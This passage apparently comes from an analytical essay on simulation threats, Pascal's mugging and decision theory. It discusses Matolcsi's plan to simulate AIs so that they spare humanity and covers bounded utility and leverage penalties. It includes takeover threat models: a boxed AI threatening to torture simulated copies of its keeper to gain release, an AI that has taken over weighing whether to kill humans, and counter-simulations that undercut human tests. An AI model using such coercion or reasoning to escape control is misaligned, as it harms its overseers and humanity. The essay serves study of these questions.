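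To defend the third claim, Elga imagines that the researchers wake only Al after heads and only the duplicate after tails. Whoever wakes remembers being Al. If he trusted that memory, he would conclude that the coin had landed heads, whichever way it had landed. Elga thinks the person who wakes has learned nothing about the coin and should stay at 10%.

*A Bayesian View on the Dr. Evil Scenario* (2021) argues that this defence is circular, because the third claim is justified only for someone who already accepts that the two positions are equally likely. The paper still finds the principle reasonable and agrees that Dr. Evil should surrender. Weatherson, in *Should We Respond to Evil With Indifference?*, rejects the principle itself. He thinks such principles usually confuse uncertainty with risk. They treat a person who has no idea which of two people they are as if they knew the chance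 of being either one was one half. He also argues that such principles lead to incoherent views in some paradoxical cases.

The threat can work without an exact figure for Dr. Evil's credence that he is the duplicate. If torture is ten times as bad for him as giving up his plans, he should surrender whenever that credence is above 1/11.

### The AI in the box

In a well-known thought experiment, an AI makes the same threat while confined to a box, where it can only exchange text with its keeper, Dave. It tells him that if he doesn't release it, it will create several million conscious copies of him, each of which will relive his last five minutes. Any copy that also refuses to release the AI will be tortured for a thousand subjective years. The AI then asks Dave how certain he is that he is outside the box.

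Dave has reasons for doubt that Dr. Evil lacks. The AI may be lying. It could also hardly reconstruct his brain from a text conversation, although a simulated Dave with invented memories could not compare them with the real Dave's to notice the difference. A better reason for doubt is that the AI gains nothing by torturing anyone after Dave has refused. But if he believes the threat, and thinks millions of people in his position will suffer if he and they refuse, he cannot dismiss those people as a trivial simulation, because their choices control whether they spend a thousand years in agony.

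### What stake weighting recommends

In the estate case, suppose the simulator again runs a million copies of the agent. It could offer each copy 2 million units for ceding or threaten each with a harm of 2 million units for keeping. The table gives the agent's total over base reality and all the copies, counting a copy that is neither rewarded nor harmed as zero.

| | No simulator | Agent cedes | Agent keeps |
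|---|---|---|---|
| Offer | 10¹² | 2 × 10¹² | 10¹² |
| Threat | 10¹² | 0 | −10¹² |

Ceding is better than keeping by 10¹² units in both rows, so an agent that weights by stakes cedes in both. It ends up with twice what it would have had without the simulator if it cedes after the offer, but if it cedes after the threat, it loses the estate and receives nothing.

Matolcsi's claim that expected values cannot be hacked is therefore false as he stated it. He thought that whatever moves an agent that acts on expected value would be a fair deal. A threat moves the agent because the stakes in the simulations really are high, but the result is not fair.

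Threats also avoid the large use of resources that influence required in the previous section. A simulator whose offer succeeds has to reward every copy, whereas one whose threat succeeds only has to run the simulations, since no copy refuses and there is nobody to harm.

### Policies of ignoring threats

When a threat fails, the simulator has run the simulations and perhaps carried out the harm without getting the estate. A simulator that can predict that the agent will refuse therefore has no reason to threaten it. The usual advice is to be an agent that ignores threats and accepts good offers.

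How well this works depends on how much it deters. Let a be the chance that someone threatens an agent known to give in, and b the chance that someone threatens an agent known to refuse. If the estate is worth B and the total threatened harm is H, giving in has an expected value of (1 − a) × B, and refusing has an expected value of B − b × H. Refusing is better when

b × H < a × B

In the example above, H is twice B, so a policy of refusing is better only if it cuts the chance of a threat by more than half. If a is 0.5 and b is 0.01, refusing is worth 0.98 × B and giving in is worth 0.5 × B. But if the harm is a hundred times the value of the estate, refusing is worth nothing on average, and the agent would do better to give in. Larger threats require more reliable deterrence, and the Pascal's mugger in the next section makes a threat so large that almost no deterrence would be enough.

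An agent that weighs only the causal effects of its act cannot use this reasoning once it has received a threat. Its chance of being the real owner is about one in a million, so ceding has an expected loss of about a million units. Keeping has an expected loss of about 2 million units, because the agent is almost certainly a copy. It therefore cedes, and a simulator that foresees this will threaten it.

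An agent that chooses one policy for all its copies is still vulnerable to threats. The four steps described earlier add up the consequences for every correlated copy, but they treat the probabilities of the possible worlds as fixed. If one of those worlds contains a million threatened copies, an agent following the steps should cede. To do better, the agent must also consider that the simulator predicts its policy before deciding whether to threaten, so the policy affects how probable the threatening world is. Under updateless decision theory, the agent reasons this way and should refuse even after deterrence has failed and the copies exist. DiGiovanni's objection to acting on what an earlier self would have wanted applies here too, with worse consequences, since refusing now leads to torture.

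Matolcsi thinks there is a decent chance that the first AI to take over will reason causally, as he believes many people do. One of his readers replied that people don't reason this way, as their natural responses to threats show.

The simulator can have a policy too. It might commit to threatening everybody and carrying out every threat, whatever the victims' policies are. Refusing such a simulator leaves both sides worse off, so each side wants to commit first and make sure the other knows. An agent may be able to avoid this contest by declining to examine the other side's commitments. That should be easier with a distant simulator, because the agent learns of the threat only by reasoning about who might be simulating it. But an agent that refuses to think about simulators will also miss their offers. An agent with the "anti-social" goal from Nelson's list of obstacles would protect the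 estate but also turn down an offer of ten planets in exchange for one, because that goal rules out manipulation by rewards as well as by punishments.

### Telling threats from offers

An agent with this policy needs to know which proposals are threats. A natural test is to count a proposal as a threat if refusing it would leave the agent worse off than if the simulator had never existed, and as an offer otherwise. This prevents some offers from being redescribed as threats. For example, a simulator that could give 1,000 paperclips but promises only 100 could be described as threatening to withhold 900, but its proposal is still an offer because the simulator's existence has not made the agent worse off.

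The simulator's motives complicate the test of whether the agent is worse off because the simulator exists. Suppose the simulator enjoys torturing the copies and would do it anyway, but offers to stop in return for something. The agent is worse off because the simulator exists, but a policy of refusal would not have prevented the torture, so the agent may as well consider the offer. Ignoring threats is meant to stop people from making them, which works only if the harm depends on how they expect the agent to respond. Even a taste for cruelty could depend on that expectation, if the simulator acquired it long ago in order to bargain better.

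In *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, Matolcsi wants simulated AIs to be better off than if they had never been created, even if they refuse to cooperate. Even an AI that harms the humans would get a server to run on. He gives this condition partly for moral reasons and partly to keep the proposal from counting as a threat. He thinks simulators should do everything they can to ensure that whatever they create is eventually glad to have been created.

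Matolcsi accepts that this rule could have terrible consequences. Suppose people accidentally build an AI that is always miserable, hates having been created, and still wants to turn the universe into paperclips. It could work out that simulators who follow the rule would never create it, so it must be in base reality, or at least not in one of their simulations. It could then kill everyone without fear of losing a reward. Matolcsi would keep the rule anyway, and thinks such an AI is unlikely.

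Soares argued that the simulations could still be a threat to an AI that cares about its own experiences and weights them by how many instances have them. He thought that a sane AI of this kind would ignore the plan. The survival bargain from the previous section shows how the threat can arise. Without simulators, an AI that has taken over is certain to survive. Suppose that simulators make it 50% confident that it is in a simulation. In the simulation, it has a 25% chance of survival if it harms the humans and is certain to survive if it hands over power. If it harms them, its overall chance of survival is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.625. If it hands over power, and would have a 90% chance of surviving that in base reality, its overall chance is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.95. Both are below 1, so the simulators have made its prospects worse whatever it does. If it cares instead about how many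 of its instances survive, the simulations can only raise the total.

Matolcsi denied that he was threatening AIs or fooling them into acting against their interests, since he meant to offer them only deals that were good from their own point of view.

### Rivals and the brain race

Elga had a related worry, that his conclusion could let a "brain race" decide whether the Earth survives. Dr. Evil could have prepared for the message by filling his battlestation with hundreds of brains in vats that have the same experiences as him and will each be tortured if they surrender. With 300 brains and one duplicate, his chance of being a brain is 300/302, or about 99%, so he should not surrender. The Force could respond with thousands of duplicates, and Dr. Evil with millions of brains.

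A referee objected that Dr. Evil remembers building the brains, so he should know he isn't one of them. Elga replied that whoever has the memory can trust it as a record of what Dr. Evil did, but not as evidence of being Dr. Evil.

The agent with the estate could face a similar contest over rewards. Suppose that one simulator, the buyer, runs N₁ copies and pays each s₁ for ceding. A rival runs N₂ copies and pays each s₂ for keeping. The agent cannot tell whose simulation it might be in. It should cede when

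N₁ × s₁ − N₂ × s₂ > B

If the buyer and the rival each run a million copies, and the buyer pays 2 million units per copy while the rival pays 1.5 million, the net incentive to cede is 2 × 10¹² − 1.5 × 10¹² = 5 × 10¹¹. That is half the value of the estate, so the agent keeps it, although it would have ceded it without the rival. The rival can win with a smaller payment because the estate's value is also a reason to keep it.

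Rivalry can also get the agent a better deal. If the buyer would pay up to 3 × 10¹² units for the estate, the rival has to pay slightly more than 2 × 10¹² to stop the sale. The agent then keeps the estate and receives the payment, which together are worth more than 3 × 10¹². With only one bidder, it might have received little more than the estate was worth. This assumes that the simulators can predict each other's bids and that the agent can predict what they will pay.

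### Counter-simulations

In a comment on Matolcsi's post, Lucius Bushnaq argued that an AI that has taken over can run rival simulations. After wiping out humanity, it could simulate many societies on the verge of building AI, in just enough detail to fool a young AI, and let the AIs inside pursue their goals undisturbed. A young AI would then expect most simulations of its situation to be harmless.

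If humans win with a small probability p and run s simulations when they do, the AI needs to run about s × p / p′ simulations to lower the probability its younger self assigns to being in a human simulation to p′. For example, if p is 0.001 and s is one million, the AI can lower that probability to 1% with 100,000 simulations. It needs fewer than humans run because it wins about a thousand times as often, so each of its simulations carries about a thousand times as much weight as one of theirs.

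Matolcsi replied that running simulations takes fewer resources than rewarding the copies inside them. The AI would have to offer those copies more than humanity does, and some humans would give many planets to save one Earth, while an AI that values every planet equally would not.

The totals support him if the AI wants as many paperclips as possible. Copies that get nothing regardless of what they do add zero to both sides of the calculation, so a billion of them would lower the AI's credence that humans were testing it but wouldn't change its decision. Giving the copies paperclips wouldn't help either, because the paperclips would come from planets the AI already owned.

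Counter-simulations could work for an AI that cares about its chance of survival. Nelson had listed this possibility among his obstacles, and Matolcsi said he didn't know how to reason about an AI that conquers the universe and then grants eternal life to copies of its younger self. Such an AI might decide not to hand over power. Matolcsi still thought it would spare the humans on Earth, because doing so would take few resources and would improve its chances if humans were running the simulation.

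Bushnaq doubted that this contest would happen. He compared it to two people bargaining over a pie that one of them would almost certainly win in a fight. The weaker person can expect a share roughly proportional to their chance of winning, and simulations do not increase that share. He didn't know whether humanity's share would give it a year or a billion years. Greenblatt answered that a hundred-millionth of the expected resources should be enough to keep people from being killed.

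Dave could use counter-simulations against the AI in the box. He could resolve that, if he ever controls a friendly superintelligence, he will have it simulate him at the terminal a great many times and give every copy that refuses a long and happy life. Under stake weighting, this defence works only if the promised happiness outweighs the threatened torture. If Dave thinks no amount of happiness can make up for a thousand years of torture, it will not work, however many copies he plans to reward.

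### Competing bids

Soares did not expect most of humanity's competitors to be simulators. He imagined an AI in another doomed branch that would turn its last two planets into paperclips if the local AI turned its own last planet into staples. The other AI's branch might also have more measure than the branches where humans survive, which would make its offer worth more.

If both AIs value every planet equally and give the branches the same weights, they have nothing to trade, like the paperclip and staple makers in the previous section. For the example to work, one of them would need to be better at making what the other wants, or to have a special use for particular planets. Matolcsi mentioned a possible gain from making objects that work as both paperclips and corkscrews, but this would not compete with an offer for Earth.

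The most dangerous competitors would want Earth in particular, but for something other than its people. Matolcsi thinks they are rare, because few beings elsewhere want to protect anything here. A reader suggested that the descendants of other animals might be rivals to humans. In the Triassic, the ancestors of crocodiles may have been more likely than the ancestors of humans to eventually produce a powerful civilisation. In worlds where the crocodile lineage or crows produced one, they might offer something in exchange for the protection of their relatives here. Matolcsi doubted that such civilisations would care much about distant relatives, since humans care little more about baboons than about hippos. Unlike crows, which never hoped their descendants would make such a deal, some of the humans who succeed will have lived through the danger and will remember fearing for their families.

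An AI that is easily moved by simulations would attract many bidders. Greenblatt expected them to compete until the last bit of its resources took as much to win as it was worth. Humans should therefore not count on getting a universe from such an AI in exchange for little, though they might still trade with whoever obtained its resources.

### When opposite rewards cancel

If nobody knows what the simulators want, perhaps the agent should assume their rewards cancel out. For every simulator that rewards an AI for sparing its makers, there might be one that rewards killing them. Others might be testing designs for solar collectors, or choosing a character for a video game. Critics of simulation arguments add that human survival is a very specific outcome, and that most of the tasks an AI might be tested on are easier without humans in the way.

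The last point conflates a simulator that grades solar collectors with one that rewards killing people. With the first kind, sparing humans means leaving a gap in the collectors for sunlight to reach the Earth. About 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the Sun's light falls on Earth, so the gap would lower the AI's score by only that fraction. For the rewards to cancel, there must also be simulators that want the humans dead, and their rewards for killing them must match the rewards for sparing them.

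Measure everything as a fraction of what the AI hopes to gain. Let G be the expected reward for sparing humans, K the expected reward for killing them, and c the cost of sparing them. The AI should spare them when

G − K > c

If G is 10⁻⁶ and c is 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰, K must be at least 99.96% of G for the AI to kill everyone. The two kinds of simulator therefore cancel out only if they are nearly symmetric, and ignorance of their aims doesn't establish that they are. But if K is larger than G, the simulators give the AI an extra reason to kill everyone.

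Matolcsi argues that G is larger because the people descended from a civilisation like ours have an obvious interest in simulating this period and in rewarding an AI that spares people like them. He thought it unlikely that many other explanations of the simulation would be as probable, though he could not rule it out. An AI might also find so many possible simulators that it ignored them all. Greenblatt thought this would not matter to an AI that values resources in proportion to their amount. Such an AI would compare the total resources it receives for sparing intelligent life, over all worlds, with the total it gives up by doing so. Simulators with unrelated interests don't change that comparison.

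The choice about the estate is much less sensitive to a slight imbalance, because keeping it is worth 10¹² units in base reality. A net reward of a millionth of that for ceding would not change the choice. The Oracle considered only probabilities and surrendered territory when 51% of simulators favoured the aliens. An agent that weighs stakes can ignore such a small majority unless the sums are large.

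### Would simulators agree on what to reward?

According to one ambitious argument, simulators with different aims would reward the same conduct, which would make an agent's task easier. Suppose two superintelligences meet, one that makes paperclips and one that makes thumbtacks. The paperclip maker would have a 60% chance of winning a war, but they can avoid fighting by merging into a single AI that values paperclips and thumbtacks in a ratio of 60 to 40. Superintelligences in separate universes cannot meet, but if they can predict one another, they might all adopt a common set of values in the same way. The powerful ones would give extra weight to the weak, because they might have been weak themselves. This coalition would try to satisfy everyone's values, which is close to what utilitarians say morality requires. It could reward decent people by simulating them and giving them a better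 life after death.

The merger loses most of its appeal when the parties live in different universes. The two AIs merged to avoid a war, but superintelligences that can never meet have no war to avoid. They might still gain from trade if they are good at making different things, but an AI that can fill its own universe with paperclips as efficiently as anyone else has little reason to adopt shared values. Giving extra weight to the weak also requires the powerful to honour an agreement that they would have made before they knew their position. Even if they all joined, the coalition's values would depend on what its members wanted and on how it compared one member's satisfaction with another's. Calling those values the moral law assumes that the members want the right things and that the coalition compares their satisfaction in the right way.

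A more modest argument is that a civilisation that wants to please many distant partners should look for rules that almost anyone could discover and accept by reasoning, without running simulations, rather than study each partner separately. Respect for boundaries is a plausible candidate, because living things have skins and cell membranes, and societies have fences and borders. A rule against entering someone's territory or changing their beliefs without their consent would suit very different kinds of beings. Even on this view, such norms are not so compelling that an AI would automatically discover and obey them.

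If most simulators accepted such a norm, they would disapprove of anyone using threats to obtain the estate, and some might pay the agent to keep it. But the buyer could still make an offer, since nobody can force it to respect the norm. The agent needs to know how much value backs each request, because a few rich simulators who ignore the norm could matter more than many poor ones who follow it.

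*Karma Tests in Logical Counterfactual Simulations*, a 2025 LessWrong post, proposes that future humans reward one such norm by simulating agents that falsely believe they rule their universe and giving more resources to those that treat weaker agents kindly. The simulators would alter the agents' reasoning about mathematics and logic, so that even an apparent proof that nobody could challenge them would not settle whether they were being tested. A real AI might then spare a tiny part of its universe for the weak in case it is being tested.

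Matolcsi asked how the AI would know that the test was kindness to weaker agents, since the simulators might be crystal people who care about whether anyone breaks rocks. The author answered that the AI can be kind to every weaker agent, because a universe with 10²² stars has room for humans, octopuses and insects. Matolcsi agreed that there was room for humans and mosquitoes, but not for everything that might count as an agent, or for all the agents that do not yet exist. The author also thought that evolution would rarely produce beings that want others to suffer, but Matolcsi pointed out that simulators in a world with different logic might not have evolved at all.

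He would start with partners who are easier to understand. Deals could come first between the humans and AIs that won in branches that split from ours when ChatGPT came out. Their coalition could then approach the winners from branches that split earlier, and later try beings in universes with different histories or laws. Each step would be harder, because the partners would have more alien values and might not agree on whom to include. He thought it was worth eventually attempting trade with beings for whom logic is different, but that there was a decent chance it would not work at all.

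## Handling enormous promises with tiny probabilities

The simulators considered so far ran copies of the agent and rewarded or harmed them, but a stranger can promise a reward without running anything. Suppose a stranger claims to control our world from outside and offers the agent 10⁴³ units in the outer world in exchange for the estate. The agent thinks there is a one in 10³⁰ chance that this is true. The promise has an expected value of 10⁴³ × 10⁻³⁰ = 10¹³ units, ten times what the estate is worth, so an agent that maximises expected value should hand the estate over. If the agent had found the stranger a billion times less credible, the stranger could have made up for it by promising a billion times more.

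### Two muggings

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, named this problem. In *Pascal's Mugging* (Yudkowsky, 2007), a stranger demands five dollars and threatens to use "magic powers from outside the Matrix" to simulate and kill 3↑↑↑↑3 people if refused. The arrows are Donald Knuth's notation for very large numbers. One arrow means exponentiation, so 3↑3 is 27. Two arrows repeat the exponentiation, so 3↑↑3 is 3²⁷, or 7,625,597,484,987. 3↑↑↑3 is a tower of exponents with that many 3s in it, and 3↑↑↑↑3 is far larger. A short computer program can specify this number, even though nobody could write out its digits.

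Pascal's original wager offered an infinite reward for believing in God. The usual reply is that there are many possible gods, including one who admits only atheists to heaven, and that their infinite rewards cancel out. Yudkowsky used a finite number to block this reply. The reply is harder to defend with finite amounts than with infinite ones, because two finite amounts cancel only if they are exactly equal.

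In *Pascal's mugging*, Bostrom (2009) turned the problem into a dialogue between Pascal and a mugger who has forgotten his gun. The mugger asks for Pascal's wallet and promises to bring back ten times its value the next day. Pascal thinks there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that he would. Raising the offer to 2,000 times the wallet's value doesn't persuade Pascal at first, because he doubts that the mugger has so much money and so finds the new promise much less believable.

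The mugger then says that he comes from the Seventh Dimension and can grant any finite number of happy days. Pascal puts the chance that the mugger has this power and would keep any promise at one in 10 quadrillion. The wallet is worth one happy day to Pascal, so a promise of 10 quadrillion days would break even. The mugger offers 1,000 quadrillion days instead, which gives Pascal an expected gain of 99 days, so Pascal hands over his wallet.

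If Pascal makes a mistake, it is stating his probability before he hears how much is promised. He could have insisted that a larger promise is always less likely to be true, as he did when the offer was in money. That would protect him only if the probability he assigned fell at least as fast as the promise grew.

### How the promise outgrows its probability

Credence does not fall that fast on the Solomonoff prior, which gives an n-bit hypothesis a weight of about 2⁻ⁿ. *Pascal's Muggle* (Yudkowsky, 2013) grants that this prior is enough to dismiss an offer to save a googol (10¹⁰⁰) lives. A full description of the mugger's universe and state of mind would take more than 332 bits, and 2⁻³³² is about 10⁻¹⁰⁰.

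A googolplex is 10 to the power of a googol. An agent that gives lower prior probability to worlds with longer descriptions could dismiss an offer to save that many lives only if the description were about a googol bits long, but the phrase "10 to the power of a googol" adds very little to its length. Suppose the mugger's world takes 1,000 bits to describe and the number takes another 100. The prior probability is then 2⁻¹¹⁰⁰, or about 10⁻³³¹. Multiplying a googolplex by this probability subtracts only 331 from its exponent of a googol, so the expected number of lives saved is still enormous.

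Yudkowsky thinks Bostrom's numbers are too small to show the real problem. He would put the chance that a random stranger controls the world below one in 10¹⁸, so an offer of 10¹⁸ happy days would not tempt him. He also objects to people calling every high-stakes cause a mugging, because large stakes do not imply small probabilities. *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* tests the boundary between high-stakes causes and muggings with a mugger in a pub who wants a pint of beer. The mugger's argument relies on plausible facts about humanity's long-term future and on the minute chance that an everyday action will affect it.

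Many of Yudkowsky's readers thought the possibilities would cancel out, since the mugger might kill the people only if he gets the money, just as typing QWERTYUIOP might doom or save as many people in some outer world. But his threat to kill them unless you pay is at least slight evidence that paying would save them rather than doom them. As with rival simulators, the possibilities would have to cancel almost exactly, because with 3↑↑↑↑3 lives at stake, even an inconceivably small difference in probability far outweighs five dollars.

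One reader suggested that the evidence points the other way, since a being with such powers would have better things to do than ask for five dollars. If so, the agent should refuse. But it would still be deciding based on a remote possibility about another world, without considering what else it could do with the money.

### Expected values that do not exist

The mugger is only one of endlessly many improbable stories that an agent might consider. Suppose that a first hypothesis has probability ½ and promises 2 units for some action, a second has probability ¼ and promises 4, a third has probability ⅛ and promises 8, and so on. The expected value of the action is

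½ × 2 + ¼ × 4 + ⅛ × 8 + … = 1 + 1 + 1 + …

which grows without limit. If every second hypothesis threatens a loss instead, the sum is 1 − 1 + 1 − 1 + …, which alternates between 1 and 0 and never settles. An agent that gets sums like these for both paying and refusing cannot say which is better.

De Blanc (2007) proved in *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions* that, for a wide class of agents, expected utilities converge only if the utility function is bounded, meaning that there are fixed limits on how good or bad any outcome can be. These agents give some probability to every computable hypothesis that fits their observations, and each of these probabilities has a computable lower limit. Their utility functions are also computable, so a program can work out how much they value any outcome.

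The proof uses a relative of the "busy beaver" numbers, the largest number that any of the first n computer programs prints before stopping. As n increases, this maximum exceeds any given computable function infinitely often. The lower limit on the probabilities is computable, so the maximum also exceeds 1 divided by that limit infinitely often. Each time it does, there is a hypothesis whose utility multiplied by its probability is at least 1 in absolute value. A sum with infinitely many such terms cannot converge.

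De Blanc (2009), in *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI*, extended the result to agents that act repeatedly. If their utility is unbounded in both directions, no policy has a defined expected utility. This version assumes that the agent values only its own perceptions, which de Blanc compares to caring about one's perceptions of family and friends rather than about the people themselves. Matolcsi's scope-sensitive agent cares about planets it will never see, so the theorem does not directly apply to it, though de Blanc suspects that a more general version might apply. He lists four ways to avoid this result: the agent could value something other than its perceptions, have an uncomputable utility function, rule out some computable worlds, or have a bounded utility function, which may be the simplest option.

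In claiming that simulators cannot hack an agent's expected values, Matolcsi assumes that those values are well defined. They may not be if the agent has unbounded values and a prior that gives every computable world some probability.

### Is it a fair deal?

Bostrom's mugger and Matolcsi both call an offer a "fair deal" when an agent should accept it because of its expected value. A simulator that keeps its promise must give up something worth more to the agent than the estate. The mugger gives up nothing and relies entirely on the agent's unwillingness to call his story impossible.

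Pascal's "one in 10 quadrillion" is ambiguous in the same way as Matolcsi's one-in-a-billion chance that civilisations simulate minds like ours. Suppose it is a frequency, and 10¹⁶ correlated copies of Pascal each meet a mugger, one of whom is honest. If every copy hands over his wallet, together they give up 10¹⁶ happy days and receive 10¹⁸, which is a good result for a Pascal who cares about all his copies. If the figure is instead the chance that honest muggers exist at all, then almost certainly every copy hands over his wallet and receives nothing. Even if it is a frequency, a single Pascal who handed over a wallet every second would wait about 300 million years, on average, to meet an honest mugger.

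In the discussion below *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case*, one reader told Matolcsi that agents who take such offers seriously die immediately, because anyone can keep mugging them until nothing is left. If each mugging took half of the remaining estate, the estate would be worth less than one unit after forty muggings. The reader added that real people do not pay, and he expected AI developers to train this kind of reasoning out of their models, since otherwise anyone could use it to make a model say racial slurs. Another reader compared the mugging with the St Petersburg paradox, a gamble whose possible prizes keep doubling. Nobody can reliably ruin an agent with that gamble, because whoever runs it will run out of money if the agent keeps winning, while a mugger who only makes promises has no such limit.

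Matolcsi did not directly answer the point about repeated muggings. He replied that ignorance of the simulators' aims does not protect an agent and that he wants reasonable deals with them. He did not say how to recognise a reasonable deal, and comparing expected values does not distinguish one from the mugger's offer. A policy of refusing muggers, like the policies against threats, would save the agent what future muggers would have taken, but that amount is finite, so a mugger can promise more.

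In *Probabilities are not the right concept*, Matolcsi raises a similar question about religion, asking how he should deal with the infinite reward in Pascal's Wager once he gives a probability to Jesus having risen from the dead. He prefers not to give a probability, and says he mostly acts as if Jesus was an ordinary man. An agent that takes this approach still needs a rule for how much weight to give such possibilities when it acts.

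### The leverage penalty

The economist Robin Hanson proposed such a rule in a comment on Yudkowsky's original post. Imagine a world with N people in which one person's choice decides the fate of all the others. Someone who knows only that they live in this world should think there is about one chance in N that they are the one who decides. Allowing for that, the expected number of lives that depend on their choice is

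(1/N) × N = 1

The N cancels, so the mugger gains nothing by naming a larger number. Yudkowsky calls this a leverage penalty. He points out that the agent then responds only to evidence. If the mugger does something that is a million times more likely if he is honest than if he is lying, the agent should act as if a million lives are at stake, whether the mugger has claimed power over 3↑↑↑3 people or 4↑↑↑↑4.

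The penalty still lets people believe that humanity could have a very large future. Each bit of evidence doubles the odds, so it takes about 166 bits to overcome a penalty of one in 10⁵⁰ for a future with 10⁵⁰ lives. Yudkowsky also considers the accessible universe, which he very roughly treats as enough for 10⁸⁰ centuries of life. The roughly 100 billion humans who have ever lived would share responsibility for all of it, and he puts the prior probability of being one of them at about 10⁻⁶⁸. Overcoming that takes 226 bits, and he says human eyes deliver around a million bits a second.

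A penalty of one in a googolplex, however, would take about a googol bits of evidence to overcome, more than anyone could ever receive. In *Pascal's Muggle*, a sceptic who applies this penalty refuses to pay the mugger even after he tears a hole in the sky and appears in it at a keyboard. A few days later, a colleague at the sceptic's physics institute finds simple equations that explain dark energy and fit petabytes of data. The sceptic rejects them too, because they would allow our descendants to create a googolplex of people, which would give everyone on Earth today a degree of influence he considers too improbable.

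Yudkowsky then realised that the sceptic should have paid the mugger. If the hole in the sky is a billion times more likely if the mugger is honest, paying saves an expected billion lives, even though the sceptic is still practically certain that the mugger is lying. Yudkowsky finds that state of mind suspicious. He says that if the sky really opened, he would conclude that his prior had been wrong and start listening. He admits that this is logically incoherent but thinks it is acceptable for a mind with limited computing power. He also insists on seeing the evidence, so a mugger cannot get the money by asking him to imagine it.

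On its own, the penalty leaves two problems. Before there is any evidence, paying five dollars saves one life in expectation, which is an excellent bargain. The expected value also fails to converge, because a promise to save N lives adds 1 to the sum whatever N is, and there are infinitely many such promises. Yudkowsky therefore keeps the complexity penalty as well, so that a hypothesis n bits long contributes only about 2⁻ⁿ. He offered the combination as his best idea so far and called the problem "wide-open".

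Several readers tried to get round the penalty. One imagined a mugger who threatens to create a factory farm with 3↑↑↑↑↑3 pigs. The factor of 1/N comes from counting the people one might have been, so it does not apply unless one might also have been a pig. Another reader asked about bystanders who overhear the mugger. Their choices do not affect anybody, so they seem free to believe him, while the person he is speaking to must be certain he is lying. The best answer is probably to penalise unusual locations in general, since very few of the N people would be standing in that street either.

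### Unusual influence as evidence of being simulated

The reasoning behind the penalty is similar to the argument that people who seem to live at a turning point in history are probably simulated. In both cases, very few people control a great deal, and many others might have the same experiences without that control. If there are 10²⁰ simulated Earthlings with the same experiences for every one in base reality, someone whose choices seem to affect 10⁸⁰ lives should expect to affect about 10⁶⁰.

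In *Pascal's Muggle*, Yudkowsky says that the penalty does not interact much with the simulation hypothesis, because ordinary experience is strong evidence of being an Earthling. Elsewhere, he argues that someone who applies the penalty and then sees moderate evidence of their own great influence is most likely in a simulation. Both claims can be true, because looking around a room can distinguish an Earthling from the universe's other inhabitants but not from a faithful simulation of an Earthling.

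The penalty also depends on how the agent counts observers. The self-indication assumption counts only observers in the agent's own position. The world where the mugger is honest contains just one of them, however many hostages there are, so the factor of 1/N never appears. The four steps of stake weighting also lack this penalty. They multiply the probability of the mugger's world by everything the agent controls there, including all N lives, so an agent who follows them would pay.

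An agent that follows the four steps therefore has to build the penalty into the weights of the worlds. Yudkowsky suggests imagining that each universe has a fixed amount of reality, which everything in it must share. One of his readers noted that an agent that reasons this way would also have to accept the Doomsday Argument, which concludes that humanity will probably not last long, because otherwise we would be unusually early members of it.

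### Bounded utility

The agent could instead put an upper limit on how much it values anything. Suppose it values saving n lives at

u(n) = n / (n + 10¹⁰)

Suppose an agent values saving ten billion lives at 0.5 and no number of lives at more than 1. If it gives a promise a 10⁻¹⁶ probability of being kept, the promise is worth at most 10⁻¹⁶ to it, however many lives are promised. Saving one life for certain is worth about 10⁻¹⁰, so the agent ignores Bostrom's mugger and saves the life.

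But this agent soon stops caring about scale. Saving 10¹³ lives is worth 0.999001 to it, and saving a thousand times as many is worth 0.999999. A 99.9% chance of saving the larger number has an expected utility of 0.998999, so the agent would choose to save the smaller number for certain. It would give up almost ten thousand trillion lives to avoid one chance in a thousand of saving nobody. A higher limit would only move the problem to larger numbers. Matolcsi's theory also requires a scope-sensitive agent, which this one no longer is.

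A limit also makes simulation capture easier. An agent close to its limit is much like Rolf Nelson's rogue AI, which had little to gain from taking the Earth. A simulator with a modest, believable offer can persuade such an agent to give up most of what it owns, even though the agent is safe from muggers who promise the impossible.

Replacing an unbounded utility function with a bounded one can change an agent's choices between gambles, even if it keeps every outcome in the same order. The walker with the umbrella, for example, chose differently when the values changed but their order stayed the same. In a comment on Yudkowsky's post, one reader argued that nobody loses anything by giving up unbounded utilities, because any unbounded function f can be replaced by f / (f + 1), which never exceeds 1 and preserves the order of outcomes. That argument holds only when the agent knows which outcome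 each choice will bring.

*Expected Qualitative Utility Maximization* summarises a more persuasive argument for a limit on utility, from the economist Robert Aumann. If utility were unbounded, then for any probability, however small, some prize would be so good that a person should give up a long and happy life for that chance of winning it. The paper replies that giving the long and happy life infinite utility avoids this. But then even a tiny chance of such a life outweighs any finite good, so a mugger could get someone to give up any finite good by promising them such a life.

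It is harder to settle whether a limit is morally acceptable. When a reader said that killing 3↑↑↑↑↑3 puppies did not feel much worse than killing 3↑↑↑↑3, Yudkowsky awarded him a mock prize for insensitivity to scope. It is difficult to explain why a death should matter less because many others have already happened. Defenders of a limit can answer that a utility function describes how much an agent cares, and that nothing requires the agent to care in proportion to the number of deaths.

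### Ignoring tiny probabilities

Most people would probably dismiss the mugger's story as too unlikely to matter. In the eighteenth century, the naturalist Buffon proposed treating any probability below one in 10,000 as zero, and the philosopher Bradley Monton has defended a modern version of the idea. *Thresholds for Pascal's Mugging?*, a LessWrong post from October 2025, says there has been comparatively little discussion of how to choose this threshold in a principled way. *Probabilities Small Enough To Ignore* (2015) suggests that very small probabilities violate an assumption behind expected utility theory, but concedes that the threshold remains a bit arbitrary.

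One of Yudkowsky's readers argued that people trust expected values because gains and losses average out over many similar gambles. They may therefore reasonably ignore a chance so small that nobody could ever take the gamble often enough for this to happen. This argument works for one person with one lifetime. It is less convincing for an agent that counts all its correlated copies, because 10²⁰ copies facing independent chances of one in 10¹⁶ would win about 10,000 times.

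A threshold also makes the decision depend on how the agent describes the possibilities. The chance of a flood may be one in a hundred, but the chance that the water reaches any particular height, measured to a millionth of a millimetre, is below any sensible threshold. An agent that treated each height as a separate possibility would ignore every flood.

Small risks can also add up over a sequence of choices. Suppose an agent ignores chances below one in a million, and each press of a button has one chance in two million of killing somebody. The agent would see no objection to any single press, but after two million presses, the chance that somebody has died is about 63%. It could judge the whole sequence at once, but then it has to decide where the sequence begins and ends, and whether to include other people's presses. The philosopher Petra Kosonen has shown that some rules for ignoring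 small chances also leave an agent open to money pumps, series of trades that leave it worse off whatever happens.

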